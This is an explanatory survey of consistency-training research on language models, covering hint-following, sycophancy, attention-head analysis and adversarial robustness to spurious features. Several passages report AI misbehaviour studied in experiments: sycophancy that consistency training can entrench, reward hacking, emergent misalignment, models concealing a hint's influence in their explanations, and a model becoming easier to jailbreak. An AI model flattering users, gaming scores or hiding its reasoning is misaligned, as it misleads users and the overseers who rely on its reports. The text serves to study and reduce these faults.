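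Attention consistency training (AttCT) trains a model to keep its attention weights, which set how much each token draws on every other token, similar with and without the hint. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) do this by penalising the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of weights. They scale bias so that the model scores 1 before consistency training. Averaged over five models, AttCT lowered the score to 0.019 on held-out questions, and a related method that matches states inside the feed-forward layers lowered it to 0.19. Both did much better than BCT, although ACT was the best method on MMLU questions with hints.

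Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), from Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, uses reinforcement learning. It aims to reduce a hint's influence without teaching the model to conceal that influence in its explanations. The model answers each question many times, both with and without the hint. If p̂ is the share of answers that match the hint when it is present, and p_ref is the share when it is absent, each answer earns a reward of:

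−(p̂ − p_ref)(y − p̂)

Here y is 1 if the answer matches the hint and 0 otherwise. If the hint suggests B, and the model chooses B 80% of the time with the hint and 30% without it, an answer of B earns −0.1 and any other answer earns 0.4. Training therefore lowers the rate of B until it is the same with and without the hint, and it doesn't require any particular wording.

### Correct hints lose their influence too

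All four objectives are lowest when the hint has no effect, whether or not it is right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested how this affects models' responses to correct hints. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with each method on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions, always placing a suggested answer before the question.

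They first measured how often a wrong hint changed a correct answer to the one it suggested. The table gives this rate in per cent for the kind of hint used in training, then the average for five other kinds, such as a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation:

| Training | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0, 54.6 | 55.5, 42.1 |
| BCT | 11.6, 42.1 | 35.0, 42.1 |
| ACT | 24.1, 47.9 | 23.6, 32.6 |
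| AttCT | 25.7, 48.6 | 27.4, 34.8 |
| RMCT | 9.1, 28.2 | 4.2, 18.8 |

Every method reduced the influence of the trained hint more than that of the other kinds of hint. BCT did not change the influence of the other hints on Llama.

To test selectivity, Gupta and colleagues then took questions that the model got wrong without a hint, both before and after training. They gave it either a hint that named the right answer or one that named another wrong answer. These are the percentages of questions on which the model followed the hint, before and after training:

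| Training | Gemma, right hint | Gemma, wrong hint | Llama, right hint | Llama, wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 62, 6 | 57, 5 | 63, 24 | 57, 17 |
| ACT | 66, 9 | 58, 4 | 66, 18 | 57, 15 |
| AttCT | 66, 12 | 59, 8 | 66, 21 | 56, 17 |
| RMCT | 61, 11 | 56, 4 | 58, 5 | 56, 5 |

Training reduced the influence of right hints about as much as that of wrong ones. The two drops differed by at most 7 points, and the drop was usually slightly larger for right hints. Before training, the models followed right hints only a little more often than wrong ones. Training therefore removed a mostly indiscriminate habit of following hints, but didn't teach the models to tell right hints from wrong ones.

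Training a model to follow users' hints less often can raise or lower its accuracy, depending on how often the hints are right. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions by itself. Before training, it follows wrong hints on half of those 60 and right hints on 60% of the other 40. After training, these rates fall to 5% and 10%. If half of all hints are right, accuracy rises from 57% to 60.5%. If 80% are right, accuracy falls from 73.2% to 62.6%. Training leaves accuracy unchanged when about 57% of hints are right. A test that includes only wrong hints would show a large improvement regardless of how often users' hints are right.

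In the training data, only 239 of the 1,213 hints were right. That is about 20%, less than random guessing would achieve with four options, so ignoring the hints was a sensible lesson to learn from these examples. Gupta and colleagues therefore tried two versions of BCT whose target answers took the hint into account. One treated it as evidence that is right with probability r. If p₀(a) is the model's original probability for answer a and there are K options, the new target probabilities are proportional to:

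p₀(a) · r for the suggested answer, and p₀(a) · (1 − r)/(K − 1) for every other answer

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3, and C and D 0.1 each, and the hint suggests B. With r = 0.8, the target probability of B rises to about 0.84. The other version used the answer key to keep the model's correct answers as targets, correct its wrong answers when the hint was right, and drop all other examples.

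Neither version made the models selective. Gupta and colleagues would have called a method selective if it reduced the following of right hints by at most half as much as the following of wrong ones. On Gemma, the ratio of these two reductions was 1.26 for ordinary BCT, 1.45 with r = 0.8, and 1.06 with the answer key. Both versions mainly weakened the training, so the models followed more of both kinds of hint than after ordinary BCT.

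These models were small and had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, whereas BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason in writing. A larger model might use its reasoning to check a hint. But Gupta and colleagues also cite a test of two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, in which training with a target equivalent to BCT's made the models agree less often with users who suggested the right answer.

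### The hint's position and the remaining errors

Moving a hint doesn't change what it says, so a model that had learned to ignore hints should ignore them anywhere in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues placed the same hints in four positions and measured how much of the original tendency to follow wrong hints each method removed. The table gives the percentage for Gemma, then for Llama. A negative number means that the model followed hints more often than before training:

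| Training | Before the question | Before the options | After the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 95.1, 72.0 | 88.5, 45.5 | 40.3, −15.2 | 18.0, −20.7 |
| ACT | 92.0, 92.5 | 79.1, 69.8 | 12.7, 9.5 | 9.3, 7.1 |
| AttCT | 91.2, 92.0 | 78.4, 66.5 | 6.4, 7.4 | 2.5, 5.4 |
| RMCT | 92.4, 97.3 | 91.8, 92.3 | 54.2, 74.7 | 38.2, 61.5 |

The models became less sensitive to hints, but how much less depended on the hint's position, which is also a superficial feature. The effect was weaker when the hint came after the answer options, and for ACT and AttCT it almost disappeared. RMCT on Llama depended least on position and still removed more than 60% of the tendency to follow hints at the end of the prompt. Hints after the options were also stronger to begin with, but the pattern remained among hints of similar original strength. New wordings of the hint made little difference.

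Varying the position of the hints during training helped with this. BCT with hints in all four positions also worked at the end of the prompt, on both models. But on Llama it halved the effect for hints before the question, and it made neither model more selective. This version is closer to Chua and colleagues' original recipe, which also varies the position, so the table understates how well BCT works when used as its developers intended.

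Gupta and colleagues had already identified a small group of attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, as carrying hints to the answer. To find out what had changed inside the models, they took each remaining error caused by a hint and reset these heads to their values on the same prompt without the hint. This corrected between 59.8% and 91.0% of the errors, depending on the model and method. In the untrained models, it corrected 81.8% for Gemma and 65.0% for Llama. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12.1%.

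Training had therefore left the route from the hint to the answer in place. For ACT and AttCT, most of the change was in earlier layers. For either of two blocks of layers before the special heads, copying the trained attention weights into the original model reproduced 49% to 73% of the corrections. These methods seem to reduce how much of the hint reaches the heads, which could explain why a hint in a new position still reaches them.

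Some of BCT's benefit may not come from consistency. When Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma on the same answers with the hints removed, they got two thirds of BCT's improvement on the kind of hint used in BCT's training. The same method made Llama follow hints more often.

### When the behaviour being copied is bad

Consistency training spreads existing behaviour to more prompts, so it can spread a fault. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They deliberately trained 108 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to misbehave, then applied seven methods, including BCT and ACT. Most of the other methods had the model produce several answers or revisions, selected some by a measure of agreement or quality, and trained the model on those.

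Whether consistency training helped depended on the fault. It usually reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), and the two best methods did so in 80% of runs. It also tended to reduce emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad advice leads to broader bad behaviour. But it usually increased sycophancy, which fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

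Africa and Mani prove that generating k answers and keeping the one with the highest score increases misalignment if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be misaligned, and reduces it if they are less likely to be. In the first case, a larger k increases misalignment further. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are sycophantic. The highest-scoring of three answers is sycophantic with probability 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, if sycophantic answers always score higher, and 0.6³, or about 22%, if they always score lower.

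In most of the experiments, however, the score had little relation to misalignment, so selection can't explain most of the changes. Simply fine-tuning a model on its own answers accounted for much of the reduction in the less stable faults. Selection and revision contributed more to the growth of sycophancy. The paper suggests that faults which vary from one sample to the next tend to average out, while stable faults get stronger.

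This is consistent with the improvements Irpan and colleagues found. Their models mostly answered well without the hint, and in their safety experiments they trained only on prompts where the model's original behaviour was safe. They acknowledge that without such a filter, the training could make a model consistently unsafe.

Behaviour that suits one kind of prompt can be wrong for another. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to keep Gemma-3-27B calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. Its average frustration score, on a scale of 0 to 10, fell from 4.50 to 0.54, but attempts to get harmful answers from it succeeded 87% of the time, up from 49%. They suggest that the model had learned to stay engaged under pressure, which is wrong when it should refuse. Other combinations of training and test prompts worked better. For example, training against attempts to bypass safety rules cut the model's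 bias towards users' suggestions by more than half.

### Teaching a model when to change its mind

The results for correct hints resemble findings from research on persuasion. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tested models on equal numbers of attempts to talk them out of right and wrong answers. Training only to resist persuasion protected the right answers but left the models unable to accept corrections. Training only to accept persuasion had the opposite effect. Training to do both gave the best overall accuracy.

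Balanced training also helped when two models discussed a question. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was paired with a weaker 8-billion-parameter one, the pair's accuracy originally depended on which model spoke first. Training for resistance or acceptance alone didn't fix this and lowered accuracy, while balanced training gave good results in either order. It made the models less sensitive to speaking order, a superficial feature, by making them more responsive to whether a suggestion was right.

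Gupta and colleagues describe another promising result, from reinforcement learning on hints that were right half the time. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct rather than whether it matched an answer given without the hint, and the trained models still performed well when the hint was right. Both methods require knowing which answers are correct, a requirement that consistency training was meant to avoid.

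### The case for consistency objectives

*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should use consistency objectives more widely. Training normally scores each answer separately, but some faults appear only when one compares answers. A model that praises an essay when the user says they like it, and criticises it when they don't, may give two replies that each look reasonable. Checking whether two answers agree is also often easier than writing the correct one, so consistency can provide a training signal where no answer key exists.

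They also use "consistency" in a broader sense than invariance. Their general objective states that if a relation R holds between two inputs, a relation S should hold between the outputs:

φ = 1[R(x₁, x₂) → S(y₁, y₂)] − 1

The value is 0 if the answers satisfy the rule and −1 if they break it. S can require the answers to be the same or to differ. For example, if one statement contradicts another, a model that calls the first true should call the second false. Under such a rule, keeping the same answer after an antonym substitution would count as inconsistent, so the framework can penalise obstinate errors as well as fickle ones.

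This answers the general objection to consistency better than it answers the objection about hints. For sycophancy, Pres and colleagues define R as two prompts with the same meaning that reveal different user preferences, and S as two answers with the same meaning. This rule still treats the user's view as uninformative in every case. A selective rule would have to distinguish good suggestions from bad ones, which would again require the developer to know or estimate the right answer.

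The paper accepts that a model could satisfy a consistency rule by giving vague or overly cautious answers. It recommends combining the rule with ordinary helpfulness training, or limiting how far the model can move from its original behaviour. It calls it an open question when consistency causes "harmful rigidity", and does not argue that developers should make language models perfectly consistent.

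### Robust features can be irrelevant

Smoothing can also harm a model by changing which features it uses. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) distinguishes robust features from non-robust ones. A feature g(x) is a number computed from the input x, and the label y is +1 or −1. The feature is useful if y·g(x) is positive on average. It is robust if this average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. For instance, if an attacker can change every feature by 0.2, a feature equal to 0.1y is useful but non-robust, and one equal to 2y is robust.

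One explanation of why models are vulnerable to adversarial attacks is that ordinary training uses both robust and non-robust features, since both improve accuracy, and attacks exploit the non-robust ones. Adversarial training makes the model rely on robust features instead. But "robust" here means only that a feature is hard to disturb, so a feature can be robust on the training data and still have no valid connection to the label.

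A classifier with two features shows how this can go wrong. The core feature equals y and always will. The spurious feature equals 0.5y in the training data, but its sign may flip elsewhere. The classifier's score is w₁ times the core feature plus w₂ times the spurious one, and it must reach a margin of 1 on the training data:

w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1

The distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights, so with the margin fixed, the most robust classifier has the smallest dual norm. For attacks of limited Euclidean size, the best weights are proportional to (1, 0.5), which gives (0.8, 0.4). These weights put the boundary at a distance of 1.12, compared with 1 for the core feature alone, so using the spurious feature makes the classifier slightly harder to attack. But if the spurious feature's sign flips, the margin falls from 1 to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

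The outcome changes with the limit on the attack and the size of the spurious feature:

| Limit on the attack | Weights if spurious feature is 0.5y | Margin after flip | Weights if it is 2y | Margin after flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all changes | (0.67, 0.67) | 0.33 | (0.33, 0.33) | −0.33 |
| Euclidean distance | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.6 | (0.2, 0.4) | −0.6 |
| Largest single change | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0.5) | −1 |

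When an attacker has a fixed total budget, the attacker must divide it between features if the classifier uses more than one. When the limit applies to each feature separately, the attacker can change every feature by the full limit, so the classifier uses only the feature that gives the most margin per unit of weight. This is the core feature when the spurious feature is 0.5y, but when the spurious feature is 2y, the classifier drops the core feature and gets every example wrong after the flip.

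Both features predict the training labels perfectly here, so ordinary training could also end up using the spurious one. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied a case that separates the two kinds of training. In their regression model, the output depends only on the core features plus some noise, so with enough data ordinary training gives the spurious features no weight. If θ contains the weights and σ_θ² is their average squared prediction error, they prove that the adversarial loss is:

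(1 − 2/π) σ_θ² + (√(2/π) · σ_θ + ε‖θ‖\*)²

Here ε is the size of the attack and ‖θ‖\* is the dual norm. When ε is zero, the expression reduces to σ_θ², the ordinary loss. As ε grows, the size of the weights matters more, and smaller weights spread over more features can lower the adversarial loss even if they add some prediction error. In simulations with two core and three spurious features, reliance on the spurious features rose with ε under the two total-budget attacks. Under maximum-norm attacks, it rose only when the spurious features were larger than the core ones, as in the example. The result assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which is rarely true of real data.

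### Evidence from images, and from language models

Moayeri and colleagues tested the prediction by comparing ordinary image classifiers with twenty adversarially trained ones, ten trained on Euclidean attacks and ten on maximum-norm attacks. One test measured how much accuracy fell when an object's background came from a random class instead of its own. Accuracy fell more than it did for ordinary networks in nine of the ten Euclidean models and five of the ten maximum-norm models. One strongly trained Euclidean model lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for its ordinary counterpart.

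A second test used pictures of land birds and water birds, and 95% of the training pictures showed the bird against its usual background. All ten Euclidean models and six of the maximum-norm models had a larger gap in accuracy between usual and unusual backgrounds than ordinary models did.

Adversarially trained networks are generally less accurate, so to compare the models fairly, Moayeri and colleagues measured each model's accuracy relative to its score on ordinary images. All the models had similar relative accuracy on images with noise or blur, which leave the link between objects and backgrounds intact. The adversarially trained models did relatively worse on photographs of household objects in unusual settings and positions. Their relative accuracy therefore fell where a spurious correlation broke, as the theory predicts.

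For language, the theory suggests looking for features spread over many words, and word overlap may be one. An attacker who can change each embedding slightly, or replace only a few words, will struggle to remove the overlap between two long sentences but can easily disturb a single "not". Robust training could therefore favour overlap over negation, even though negation is the better guide to entailment. This is only a hypothesis, since a model's hidden states can represent negation as strongly as they represent overlap.

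Africa and Mani tested whether consistency training changes how much language models rely on a spurious cue. They trained models on restaurant reviews in which the word "ambiance" was correlated with ratings of 3 to 4, then reversed this relationship in the test. Consistency training had almost no overall effect on how much the models relied on the word. But five of their seven methods train a model on its own answers, which already reflect the shortcut, and don't search for the most harmful change, so the result is weak evidence about adversarial training.

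Gupta and colleagues' experiments give a clearer example of a stable but irrelevant feature. After rate-matching training, Gemma answered D on 54% of questions without hints. A preference for D does not help answer the question, but it makes a model less likely to follow hints that suggest A, B or C. When Gupta and colleagues corrected for this preference, the method removed only 18% of the influence of hints placed just after the options, compared with 54% before the correction. At five of the seven learning rates they tried on Gemma, training ended with the model giving the same letter, or no readable answer, to at least 95% of validation questions.

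Researchers could test Moayeri and colleagues' prediction directly by training the same model against embedding attacks of increasing size, under both Euclidean and maximum-norm limits, and measuring its accuracy on the HANS examples where word overlap gives the wrong answer. If the prediction holds for language models, that accuracy should fall as the attacks get larger, even while the model becomes more stable on ordinary examples.
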